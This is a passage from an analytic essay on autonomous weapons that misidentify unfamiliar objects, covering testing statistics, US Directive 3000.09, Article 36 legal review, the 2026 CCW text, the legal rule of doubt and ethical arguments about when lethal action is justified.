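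One obstacle is the lack of feedback in target recognition. The Monopoly simulator gives an agent exact and truthful reports, so if a fine changes, the agent's prediction proves wrong as soon as someone pays it. A recogniser that labels a combine harvester a tank gets no such correction. Holder and colleagues call image recognition a perceptual task, in which an agent has to ask for labels because it cannot learn from the results of its own actions. A missile in flight usually has no one to supply those labels.

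An agent can also explore a game with little risk. It could have found the rule about colour groups by buying the green properties and building on them, and losing the game would have hurt nobody. A weapon that attacked an unfamiliar vehicle to identify it would get that information only after causing harm.

The changes were also bounded. The program that found the $23 fine worked because its designers knew that there was a fine, that it was a number and that it might change. Thai and colleagues' agent could also detect entirely new actions, but the simulator reported which actions had occurred. This is a closed-world assumption about change, because the agent allows for new rules, but only ones that its model and the simulator's reports can express. Xu (2024), in *What Do You Mean by "Open World"?*, calls such settings partially open and warns that they can shift attention to skills for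 one problem.

*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the formalisms of machine learning leave out uncertainty that nobody can quantify. If so, a longer list of possible changes would not be enough. On a battlefield, several things may also change at once, and the enemy chooses some of the changes for the damage they do.

Checking predictions against events could still help when a sensor watches an object for long enough. If Patriot classifies an object as an anti-radiation missile, the object should keep flying like one. The Tornado that Patriot shot down in 2003 probably would not have done so for long.

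## Rules and tests for situations nobody foresaw

Even a good open-set recogniser will sometimes be wrong about something new, so armed forces also depend on rules about how to test a weapon and when it must stop. The United States publishes detailed rules of this kind in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.

### US Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The update lengthened it from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart of approvals, but Breaking Defense reported that it set no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) also thought the update did not radically change the policy, and called it an inadequate response to the risks.

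On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July. The clauses discussed here are from the 2023 version, and the update may change them.

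The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will work as expected in realistic surroundings, against an enemy who adapts and uses practical countermeasures. Tyres on bombers and metal sheds on tanks are such countermeasures. But testers can only try those someone has thought of, and a test plan from early 2022 would probably not have included a tank inside a metal shed.

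The weapon must also complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, the policy requires it to abstain, either by ending the engagement or by getting more input from an operator before continuing. A weapon needs only a clock and a position fix to detect that it has run out of time or left its area, but neither helps it notice that the object ahead is unlisted. A weapon built on the overconfident Air Force missile detector could have attacked the wrong objects while staying within its time and area limits. A commander could add limits on other things that a weapon can measure, such as ruling out the sensor angles missing from its library.

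Asking an operator requires a radio link, which the autonomous Molniyas lacked, so under such a rule they could only have broken off.

Developers who change a fielded weapon's software have to test it again, including with regression tests, which check that functions that worked before the change still work. A modified weapon also needs new approval from senior officials if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those they approved before. Developers always know when they have changed the software but, as Moore pointed out, they may not hear that the enemy has changed a vehicle. The tyres did not change the software of any recogniser trained on bare bombers, so their appearance would not have triggered the retesting required after a software change.

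The directive does not require senior approval for operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack. A Patriot battery guarding a base in automatic mode would probably qualify for this exemption, but the testing rules would still apply to it.

Congress may put parts of the directive into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that repeats the directive's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill does not specify what that judgement would look like, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but it would require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. The reporting duty may be more useful for dealing with unforeseen situations, because failures nobody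 foresaw often first come to light as incidents. Reports help only if they reach the weapon's operators, and the test results on Patriot's misclassified tracks never did.

### What clean trials prove

Suppose a weapon fails with probability p in each trial. The probability of n trials without a single failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that such a result leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

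(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 in the rule of three is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%. If it were higher, a run of 300 trials without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty.

| Trials, all without failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures at that rate in 10,000 uses |
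|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9,500 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

A single failure raises the limit considerably. One failure in 300 trials leaves a rate of up to about 1.6% plausible.

Some dangerous failures are too rare for tests of this size to catch reliably. Patriot fired two mistaken shots in 2003, or about one per 20,500 coalition sorties. If each sortie counts as one trial, which is crude, a test with 3,000 friendly flights would have had an 86% chance of ending without a mistaken shot.

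The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and represent the conditions of use. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force, notes that most current AI models are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. Randomness comes from the inputs, for example from sensor noise, faulty equipment and weather. Showing a recogniser the same image 300 times therefore counts as one trial, and 300 images of one lorry taken on one afternoon count as only a few.

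Conditions absent from the trials are a bigger problem. Let q be the share of a weapon's encounters in war that happen under such conditions. The trials put no limit on the failure rate there, which could be 100%, so the highest plausible failure rate overall is about

(1 − q) × 3 ÷ n + q

Suppose 10% of the situations a system meets in the field are unlike any in its trials, and it might fail in all of them. After 300 trials without a failure, an overall failure rate of up to 10.9% is still plausible. After 300,000, a rate of 10% is still plausible, because more trials of the same kind only reduce the possible failure rate in situations like those tested. Nobody can measure the share of untested situations from the trials, and an enemy can increase it.

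### Failures that testers cannot list

In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2021) explains why war keeps producing unforeseen conditions. An autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data from its development and testing, and combat interferes with all of these. The system may therefore perform worse in war than in tests. It will also have failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate", the known unknowns of the title.

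Some failures of automatic target recognition are foreseeable. Testers had seen Patriot misclassify tracks before the war, and anyone with a list of the angles in a target library can calculate where its gaps are. In a UNIDIR press release (2021), Holland Michel called autonomous systems unique because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Calling every failure in this field unforeseeable could excuse a developer who skipped an obvious test. The description fits better when an enemy invents something, or when a small change has a surprisingly large effect, as fuel drums did on SAIP's T-72.

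The National Academies committee found a similar gap in engineering. Engineers lack a good theoretical understanding of the way many AI models behave when their input data are noisy or corrupted, and the models often fail in brittle, unexpected ways. The committee described a persistent difficulty in knowing which requirements to test against, both for a model alone and for a weapon system that contains it.

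The committee proposed speeding up the cycle of testing and correction. It wanted designers, testers and operators to work together far more closely, with developers using feedback from the field to improve models quickly. It expected the Pentagon's usual process for hardware requirements to cause needless delay. It also repeated a national commission's advice to monitor systems while they operate. But it warned that retraining on new data can make a model worse if the data are corrupted or an enemy has poisoned them, especially if nobody notices.

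Working quickly leaves less time for trials. If a live trial takes an hour, 300 of them take twelve and a half days without a break, while Russian tactics reportedly change every week. Testers can run recorded images through a recogniser much faster, but only for conditions that somebody has already recorded. Close cooperation is also in tension with Kejriwal's call for independent evaluation. An air force could do both if builders and testers worked together on known faults while a separate team kept a set of novelties hidden from them, as SAIL-ON's evaluators did. Such a test would cover only surprises that the evaluators invented, but it would still provide some evidence of how the weapon reacts to novelty.

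### Legal review under Article 36

The directive is one government's policy, which that government can change, whereas Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is a treaty obligation. Under it, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether the Protocol, or any other international law that applies to the state, would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but its policy also requires legal reviews of weapons.

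A legal reviewer must decide whether anyone could lawfully use a weapon, and relies on testers' findings about how well it works. The law forbids weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. Whether a weapon with a recogniser meets that requirement depends on how the recogniser treats civilian vehicles in the places where an army will use it. The Protocol presumes in case of doubt that a normally civilian object is civilian, so it also matters whether the recogniser can detect when an identification is doubtful.

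Because Article 36 covers "some or all circumstances", a reviewer can approve a weapon with restrictions. The natural restriction is to the weapon's operating envelope, meaning the targets, places, weather and sensor angles for which engineers have tested it. A reviewer could approve the Sensor Fuzed Weapon for use against armoured columns in open country, but not on a road with market traffic. Such restrictions protect civilians only if commanders follow them. US policy restricted buyers of the Sensor Fuzed Weapon in much the same way, but a coalition aircraft still dropped it near al-Amar on market day.

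A legal review is even less suited to unforeseen situations than a test programme. It takes place before the weapon meets the enemy, and reviewers generally consider normal, expected use and do not have to foresee every misuse. Article 36 does not define when a modified weapon counts as new. Under the directive, any software change leads to more testing, but a lawyer who approved a recogniser in January may never see the version engineers retrained in June. States review their own weapons and have no duty under the article to publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether Russia reviewed the Molniya's list of targets.

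Reviewers can at least imagine more situations in advance. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists workshops that UNIDIR held in Geneva in 2026, where diplomats worked through realistic scenarios involving autonomous weapons and answered legal questions about each. Like a target library, a catalogue of scenarios omits cases nobody thought to include, but a lawyer can reason about a case that resembles none of the examples.

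### The September 2026 text

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty banning or restricting weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. In 2023 its parties asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4–5 September 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding. The text could form the basis of a later treaty.

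The definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system matters for target libraries. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, described one as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. According to a United Nations transcript of the last session before adoption, the chair explained that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. If it chooses objects from a category or class of targets, it falls within the definition, but a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. On this reading, a drone looking for any propane tank is covered, while a Sensor Fuzed Weapon dropped on a column that the aircrew has identified might not be.

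The best guide to the July 2026 draft is the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which endorsed the draft as a baseline. The draft prohibited using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, and it called for testing in realistic and varied surroundings. The adopted version is weaker, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

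| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Weapon functions had to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | None of these four terms |
| Body of law | All international law | Only international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict |
| Stages covered | Included design and development | No reference to either |
| Ethics | Referred to ethical considerations | No reference |

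The adopted text still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and still restricts systems that cannot comply. But it replaces predictability with a looser requirement. The chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, said that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

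A tester can check whether a weapon is reliable by measuring how often it fails, but it is harder to check whether a weapon is "understood". An operator can understand that a drone attacks whatever its network scores as a propane tank and still be unable to predict what it will do when plastic sheeting surrounds the tank. One could also read the new wording as stricter, because an army that must understand a weapon's effects in different circumstances should not use it in circumstances where nobody has tested it, though governments that want freedom of action are unlikely to choose that reading.

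The drafters circulated a revised version on 3 September, the day before the final session. Human Rights Watch says that Russia and the United States insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. Reuters reports that the United States wanted more flexibility, including on the exercise of human judgement. Türkiye joined the consensus but put on record its view that the text creates no new legal obligations, that human control need not be constant or direct, and that states do not have to share source code or training data. Without training data, an outside reviewer could hardly establish what a recogniser treats as familiar.

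A week later, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions and wanted each state to decide on its own forms of control. Austria called the outcome "quite below our expectations" and said that another round of discussion would settle nothing. By then 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty, 70 of them among the Convention's 128 parties. But the Convention makes decisions by consensus, so a majority is not enough.

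In November 2026 the parties met again to review the Convention. Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed starting treaty negotiations. According to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV, the conference instead agreed to two more years of talks to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules.

### The Red Cross position on unpredictable weapons

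The ICRC thinks states should prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. At the November conference, it contrasted such weapons with a bullet, which has a predictable path. Even a stray bullet usually lands near its line of fire, so a soldier can work out roughly who is at risk. A weapon with a recogniser may attack any object within its reach that resembles a listed target, so it may endanger people far from where its operator expected it to strike.

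The ICRC's August paper also asked for two additions. The first was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not put civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers at serious risk. The second would restrict all other autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships, military radars and missiles. Drafts up to December 2025 contained this restriction, but the July draft did not. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon programmed to attack the bus because of its military use could strike after that use had ended.

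Restricting targets in this way would rule out the propane tanks of Zaporizhzhia and the warehouses that Beskrestnov described. It would also keep target libraries short and limit them to objects that only armies use, for which a closed list does the least harm. But the recogniser could still mistake a combine harvester for a tank. The restriction would also prevent an army from sending such weapons against pickups that carry fighters, and states fighting irregular forces may resist it partly because of this military disadvantage.

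### A map drawn by a person

Sweden's ALMA drone test is an example of a different approach, in which software chooses targets only where a person has allowed it to. In September, Amir (2026) reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone's software selected and struck a target on its own, but relied on a map that a person had drawn. The test is weak evidence of reliability, because a failure rate of up to 95% is still plausible after one clean trial.

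Suppose a recogniser wrongly accepts 1% of civilian vehicles as targets. In an area with 500 of them, it will accept five on average. If a person limits the search to a smaller area with only two, the average falls to 0.02. To get the same result in the large area, engineers would have to cut the error rate to 0.004%, and they would need about 75,000 trials without an error to show they had done so. Limiting the search area also excludes unforeseen objects outside it. The software doesn't need to recognise a harvester as unfamiliar if it never searches the field where the harvester is working.

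Time limits matter for the same reason, because an area changes after the person has assessed it. If a civilian vehicle drives in every half hour, a drone will encounter, on average, one vehicle per three ten-minute searches and eight per four-hour search.

A boundary is also much easier to test than a recogniser. Engineers can fly a drone at the edge of its permitted area, jam its satellite navigation and measure how far it strays. The result does not depend on which vehicles are on the ground. The test has to cover everything the aircraft releases, since canisters on parachutes can drift, as they did at al-Hayma.

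Whoever draws the map takes over the closed-world assumption from the software, in effect vouching that anything in the area that resembles a target is one. That person can look at recent pictures, ask a local unit or wait until a market closes, which a recogniser cannot do by itself. But they can also be careless or want to hit a civilian object. In Zaporizhzhia the operators chose a fuel station, so a tighter boundary around it would only have made the drone more likely to hit the tanks. The method suits an air base, a depot or a stretch of front that civilians have left. In a town, almost every area worth attacking also contains civilian objects, and a column on the move may leave the area before the drone arrives.

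## Knowing the limits of one's competence as a condition for lethal action

A weapon may encounter an object that nobody expected, even after thorough testing and careful mapping. One principle proposed for such cases, the competence condition, is that an agent may kill only if it can tell when its own judgment is unreliable and holds back when it is. The agent could be a soldier, a commander or, on some views, a machine. No treaty contains this principle, but it extends an existing legal rule about doubt.

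Knowing the limits of one's competence is a separate requirement from accuracy. A recogniser that is right 99 times in 100 does not meet it if the one wrong answer looks just like the correct ones. A much less accurate recogniser could meet it by declining every case it would get wrong.

### The rule of doubt

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) sets a similar rule for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. In case of doubt, an attacker must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action.

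Neither article specifies how much doubt is too much. According to Schmitt and Schauss's *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), the diplomats who drafted the Protocol in the 1970s argued about this and left it open. Schmitt and Schauss, two military law specialists, think the rule cannot demand complete certainty because armies have always attacked some targets despite some doubt. In Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, the legal scholar Adil Haque compares how states and experts interpret the rule.

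| Who | How much doubt rules out an attack |
|---|---|
| Netherlands, Spain | Any doubt |
| France, United Kingdom | Substantial doubt, but the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | It varies: slight doubt may be enough if the target has little value and the possible harm is great, and only grave doubt in the opposite case |
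| Many leading military lawyers | As much as would make a reasonable attacker hold back |

All of these readings apply only once doubt exists. In Articles of War's *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (2023), the West Point law professors Nasu and Watts stress that mixed indications about a target trigger the presumption. A closed-world classifier may produce no mixed indications. If it gives a combine harvester a 99% probability of being a tank, a weapon programmed to hold fire in case of doubt will attack the harvester while following its instructions. The rule therefore protects people only if the attacker's doubt arises when it should, as the competence condition requires.

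Lawyers can judge a human attacker by what a reasonable person would have doubted, so a soldier's unfounded certainty is no excuse. There is no equivalent standard for software unless testers measure how often it misidentifies targets with high confidence.

Nasu and Watts read the presumption of civilian use in Article 52(3) as excluding means of transport, because these are not normally devoted only to civilian purposes. On that reading, the presumption does not protect a lorry carrying goats, although its driver is presumed to be a civilian under Article 50(1) in case of doubt. Schmitt and Schauss think it self-evident that doubt can also rule out attacks on objects that Article 52(3) does not list. Their view fits target recognition better, since most of the objects that a recogniser might confuse with military vehicles are other vehicles.

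### The 2023 change to the US Law of War Manual

The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but customary law binds states whether or not they sign treaties. From 2015, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. The Pentagon reversed this on 31 July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

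The new wording also does not specify how much information is enough. In Articles of War's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, a lawyer objects that some doubt almost always exists in targeting, and that advisers can no longer tell a commander how much certainty would overcome the presumption. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, also found that the changes created confusion about implementation. Articles of War's *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (2023) describes an earlier proposal that would have been easier to apply, under which an officer presumes civilian status whenever he is "not fairly confident" that the target is lawful.

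The presumption still seems to be in force, since there is no public sign that the Pentagon has withdrawn it. In 2026 Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz’s Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* relied heavily on the Manual to assess American claims about the war in Iran, though that shows only that lawyers still treat the Manual as authoritative. Practice may have moved away from the presumption. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that the defence secretary dismantled the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm, and that criticism may lead to its partial restoration.

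The Manual addresses "commanders and other decision-makers". It therefore binds the officer who launches an autonomous weapon, but offers no guidance on what the weapon's software should do after launch.

### Haque on belief and evidence

The ethical argument for a minimum level of certainty comes mainly from Haque (2012). In *Killing in the Fog of War*, he argues against what he calls the Balancing Approach, which lets the required certainty vary with military and humanitarian considerations. He argues that this approach permits soldiers to kill people who are almost certainly civilians if the military stakes are high enough.

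Haque proposes that a soldier must at least reasonably believe that a person is a combatant before intentionally killing them. Beyond that minimum, the required certainty depends on how bad an error would be. Haque considers killing morally worse than letting die, so wrongly killing a civilian counts for more than wrongly sparing a fighter who may go on to kill. Soldiers must also accept as much risk as they need to reach the required certainty, and must hold their fire if they are unwilling or unable to do so.

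In a later book, as Schmitt and Schauss explain, Haque split reasonable belief into two parts. The evidence that someone is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that he is not. It must also be weighty or reliable enough to justify forming any belief at all, rather than suspending judgment. Suppose two drones each report a 92% probability that a vehicle is a tank. Engineers have checked one drone's figures against a thousand vehicles in similar fields. The other drone is flying over jungle, and its software has never processed an image of one. Both figures favour "tank" equally, but only the first is well supported. Haque wrote the second requirement for soldiers, and it is the closest thing in the literature to the competence condition.

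Haque's example of false confidence involves human judgment. On 21 September 2015, air strikes by the US-led coalition destroyed the homes of the Razzo family in Mosul and killed four people. Drones had filmed the homes for 95 minutes over three days. The footage showed unarmed men opening a gate for vehicles, which the coalition interpreted as "access control" rather than domestic life. It did not treat the absence of weapons as evidence against this interpretation, because Islamic State fighters were known to hide them. Haque points out that men opening a gate are as consistent with a family home as with a headquarters. In the formula for pickup trucks, m equals c, so the footage should not have changed the probability. The coalition nevertheless reported that it had provided "a level of confidence".

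### The threshold argument

Chow's rule for abstention can set a minimum probability for an attack if holding fire counts as a cost only when the target is lawful. Let p be the probability that it is lawful, h the harm of attacking a protected person or object, and s the harm of sparing a lawful target. Attacking is then better only if

p > h ÷ (h + s)

If killing a civilian is nine times as bad as sparing a combatant (h = 9, s = 1), an attack needs a probability above 90% that the target is a combatant.

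Now suppose a recogniser is 95% sure that an object is a tank. As a softmax share, that figure takes for granted that the object is in the library. If the chance of that is only 60%, and if objects outside the library are not lawful targets, then

p = 0.60 × 0.95 = 57%

The probability that the target is valid is far below the threshold for attack, although the display shows 95%. Out of 100 such attacks, 43 would hit something protected. At nine units of harm each, those 43 would cause 387 units of harm, whereas holding fire all 100 times would cause 57.

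The two assumptions need checking. If the remaining 5% belongs to other military types in the library, confusing them does no legal harm and p is 60%, a small change. If some unlisted objects are lawful targets, such as new enemy vehicles, p rises, but about five in six of the unlisted objects would have to be lawful for p to reach 90%.

The 60% is harder to obtain, because softmax does not compute it and the training images contain no information about what else is on the battlefield. An open-set filter can raise it by rejecting many of the unlisted objects, and a commander can raise it by choosing a place where few exist. The table combines both methods, using filters that accept 95% of listed objects. It assumes that the recogniser's 95% stays the same for the objects that pass.

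| Chance that an object in this place is in the library | No filter | Filter that passes 20% of unlisted objects | Filter that passes 5% of unlisted objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 33% | 64% |
| 60% | 57% | 83% | 92% |
| 90% | 86% | 93% | 94% |

Only three of the nine combinations exceed 90%. Near a market, where perhaps one object in ten is a listed target, the weapon falls far short of that level even with the better filter. The weaker filter is enough where nine objects in ten are listed targets.

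A separate competence condition is redundant when someone can put a defensible number on the chance that an object is unlisted, because the agent can then include every source of doubt in p and compare p with the threshold. Without that number, the agent has no p to compare with 90%, and Haque's requirement to suspend judgment applies instead.

The ratio of nine to one is a moral judgment, and lawyers and philosophers disagree about it. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), a reply to Haque, sets the threshold at a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, so a probability of 57% would pass. Schmitt and Schauss weigh the value of an attack against the harm of a mistake, each multiplied by its probability. If the value of destroying the target is twice the harm of a mistake, and the weapon is sure to destroy whatever it hits, their inequality permits an attack whenever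 the probability that the target is military exceeds 33%, even if the target is more likely civilian than not. They warn against applying their formulas mechanically, however, and accept that an attack may never rest on speculation.

Even under the lower standards, the difference between 95% and 57% matters. A commander who trusts the displayed 95% thinks he has a wide margin, but in a slightly less favourable place the actual figure would be below 50%.

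### Human error and Arkin's case for machines

Critics of the condition can point out that people do not meet it either. The crew of the *Vincennes* misread a correct display, and the coalition was wrongly confident about the Razzo homes. Part of Heller's (2023) article on the law and autonomous weapons discusses human limits, including cognitive biases.

The condition applies to people too, so their failures are a reason for them to hold fire more often, not a reason to exempt machines. People also have a small advantage because they can find a scene odd without having studied anything like it, as a drone pilot can when he sees a tank under a metal shed. This advantage is unreliable, and stress reduces it. But soldiers are less likely to all make the same mistake about a vehicle than thousands of drones that share a blind spot because they run the same software.

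Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots will never behave perfectly in war but could eventually respect its laws better than soldiers do. Robots feel neither fear nor anger, and they could avoid scenario fulfilment, the tendency to fit new information into an expected story, which he connected with the *Vincennes*. His design included an "ethical governor", software that blocks any attack forbidden by constraints drawn from the laws of war. If such machines kill fewer civilians in total, it seems perverse to reject them for lacking self-knowledge.

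Whether a machine reduces the total number of mistaken attacks depends on how often it encounters something unfamiliar. Suppose soldiers attack the wrong object in 10% of cases, while a machine does so in 2% of familiar cases and 30% of unfamiliar ones. If 20% of cases are unfamiliar, the machine's overall error rate is 7.6%, and Arkin's argument supports using it. If the enemy makes 40% of cases unfamiliar, the machine's error rate rises to 13.2%, which is worse than the soldiers' rate.

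A monitor that stops nine in ten of the unfamiliar attacks would cut the machine's errors to 2.2 per 100 cases in the first situation and 2.4 in the second. In the first situation, however, the machine would hold back 18 times, and about 13 of those attacks would have hit a lawful target. At nine to one, the monitor is still well worth using. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why someone who cares only about total errors should usually want the monitor too. Arkin himself thought that robots could wait when an identification is uncertain, since they do not need to protect themselves.

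A conflict remains if a weapon without a monitor makes fewer errors than soldiers do under the conditions in which an army will use it. More civilians would then die if the army refused to use it. Haque's account would still forbid an attack without adequate evidence, because each victim has a claim not to be killed on a guess. *Deontological Distinction in War*, which criticizes Haque's account, gives little weight to the difference between killing and letting die where combatants have special duties to one another. Tests can't settle the moral premises behind this choice, but Arkin's side at least needs the test results, and nobody has published them for recent autonomous drones.

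### A monitor for the monitor

A system may also be incompetent at judging its own competence. A second monitor could check its judgments, but that monitor would need checking too, and the regress has no natural end.

Adding a monitor helps only if it catches objects that the others miss. If each of two monitors misses 10% of unlisted objects and their misses are independent, only 1% of unlisted objects get past both. If both monitors use features from the same network, they may miss the same objects, and then the second adds almost nothing.

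The regress can stop at a check simple enough for outsiders to test. Shaya's proposed check of viewing angles needs only geometry, and testers can count its failures. Armies similarly have instructors test a gunner rather than ask him to certify his own self-awareness. No such simple check exists for unlisted objects that resemble listed ones, and the theorems of Fang and colleagues rule out a detector that catches every kind. No machine can therefore meet the competence condition in its strict form, and probably no person can. A workable version requires that outside testers have measured how often the agent fails to notice its own errors in conditions like those of its use, and that the rate is low enough for the harm at stake.

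### Exploited hesitation and lives lost in defence

The old text of the Manual warned that fighters might take advantage of a presumption of civilian status, and that defenders might stop separating military objectives from civilians. Nasu and Watts quote Hays Parks, a Pentagon lawyer who thought the presumption put the whole burden on the attacking force. An army that knows its enemy's drones don't attack unfamiliar objects could likewise cover every tank with sheet metal so that the drones don't recognize it.

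This is a real military disadvantage, but in an attack it usually means a missed tank, which another weapon or a human pilot may still hit. The harm to civilians from ignoring the warning is greater, because fighters who hide among them are already hard to distinguish from them. Abstaining can also do harm once a weapon is in the air, as the Lancet that lost its target showed, so the best time to abstain is often before launch.

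Defence is harder because holding fire can also kill. Suppose a battery has 20 soldiers, and an approaching object is either a missile that would kill them all or a friendly jet with a crew of two. Counting only lives, h is 2 and s is 20, so the threshold is 2 ÷ 22, or about 9%. The battery should therefore fire even if the object is 90% likely to be the jet. Results like this led Haque to reject pure balancing, though his own examples concern civilians. Under his floor, the battery could not fire, which soldiers with ten seconds to decide may find intolerable.

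The drafters of the Protocol faced a similar problem. Some delegates wanted to exempt objects in areas where opposing troops were in contact, and the American delegation doubted that a soldier risking his life would give a building the benefit of the doubt. The exemption failed, but Britain and France later interpreted the rule to take account of their own troops' safety.

The competence condition is therefore most persuasive for weapons that search for targets and least persuasive for those that stop incoming fire. Even for weapons that stop incoming fire, it has some force before an engagement starts. A battery crew that knows its software confuses descending jets with missiles can arrange for a working data link, or for aircraft to test their transponders, so that it less often faces a 9% threshold with only an icon as evidence.

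### Machine, operator and commander

The requirement to know the limits of a weapon's competence could fall on the weapon itself, the person supervising it or the commander who decides where to use it. The weapon has the advantage of being present when the object appears. But Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, writes in Articles of War's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that the obligations of the law of war apply to humans, who cannot delegate them to machines. A machine that fails to abstain has therefore broken no duty, and a person has to answer for the failure. A competence statement like those of DARPA's programmes can help that person if it covers the conditions that arise.

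An operator can bring in information that is not in the software, but needs time, a radio link and independent sources to do so. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had very little of any of these. An operator who can see only the recogniser's output has no independent way to judge whether the recogniser is competent to classify the target.

The commander has more time and can decide not to launch. Trumbull illustrates this with an imaginary drone that correctly identifies 99% of armoured vehicles but mistakes 10% of school buses for them. If the search area contains ten armoured vehicles and ten buses, about 91% of the drone's targets will be armoured vehicles. With 50 buses, the figure falls to 66%. Trumbull's commander sends the drone at night, when few children would be on a bus, programs it to stay 500 feet from schools, and uses a smaller warhead where people may be nearby.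 She meets the competence condition on the drone's behalf without improving its ability to tell a bus from an armoured vehicle.

The example works because testers already knew about the problem with buses. If the drone also confused ambulances with armoured vehicles and nobody had tested it on ambulances, she would have no reason to keep it away from hospitals. Buses might also carry children at night during an evacuation. Limits on time and area protect people from unforeseen errors only to the extent that they keep the weapon away from civilian objects in general.

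A commander can understand a weapon's limits well and still know nothing about the gaps in her own information. Voss (2025) observes in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* that a leader's certainty about a target almost always comes from intelligence analysis. According to defence officials quoted in RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course*, the US government had information that the building in Minab had become a school, but it never reached the people who planned the strike.

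The law places the duty on people, and the commander is usually best placed to fulfil it, since she controls the weapon's surroundings and can refuse to use it. But she cannot see what changes after launch. Her knowledge may be enough where surroundings change slowly, as at an air base full of known bombers. If a farmer can drive into the search area at any moment, however, she should not launch a weapon that cannot itself abstain.

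American doctrine may be moving the other way. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting guidance approved in April 2026 envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". At present, humans initiate them. The guidance acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If AI initiated the actions, the system would first have to detect when it was outside its competence, and the person monitoring it would have to notice when it failed to do so.

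### Suchman on contested target categories

All of these arguments treat "lawful target" as a fact about the world that an agent may judge well or badly. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, questions this. In *Algorithmic warfare and the reinvention of accuracy* (2020), which discusses Project Maven, she distinguishes how accurately a weapon hits its designated target from what makes something a legitimate target. She argues that advocates of precise weapons tend to substitute the first for the second. In a later essay, *Imaginaries of omniscience*, she criticises military planners for treating the ambiguities of life on the ground as noise around a clear signal. She also calls this a "closed world", but she takes the phrase from the history of Cold War thinking, not from databases.

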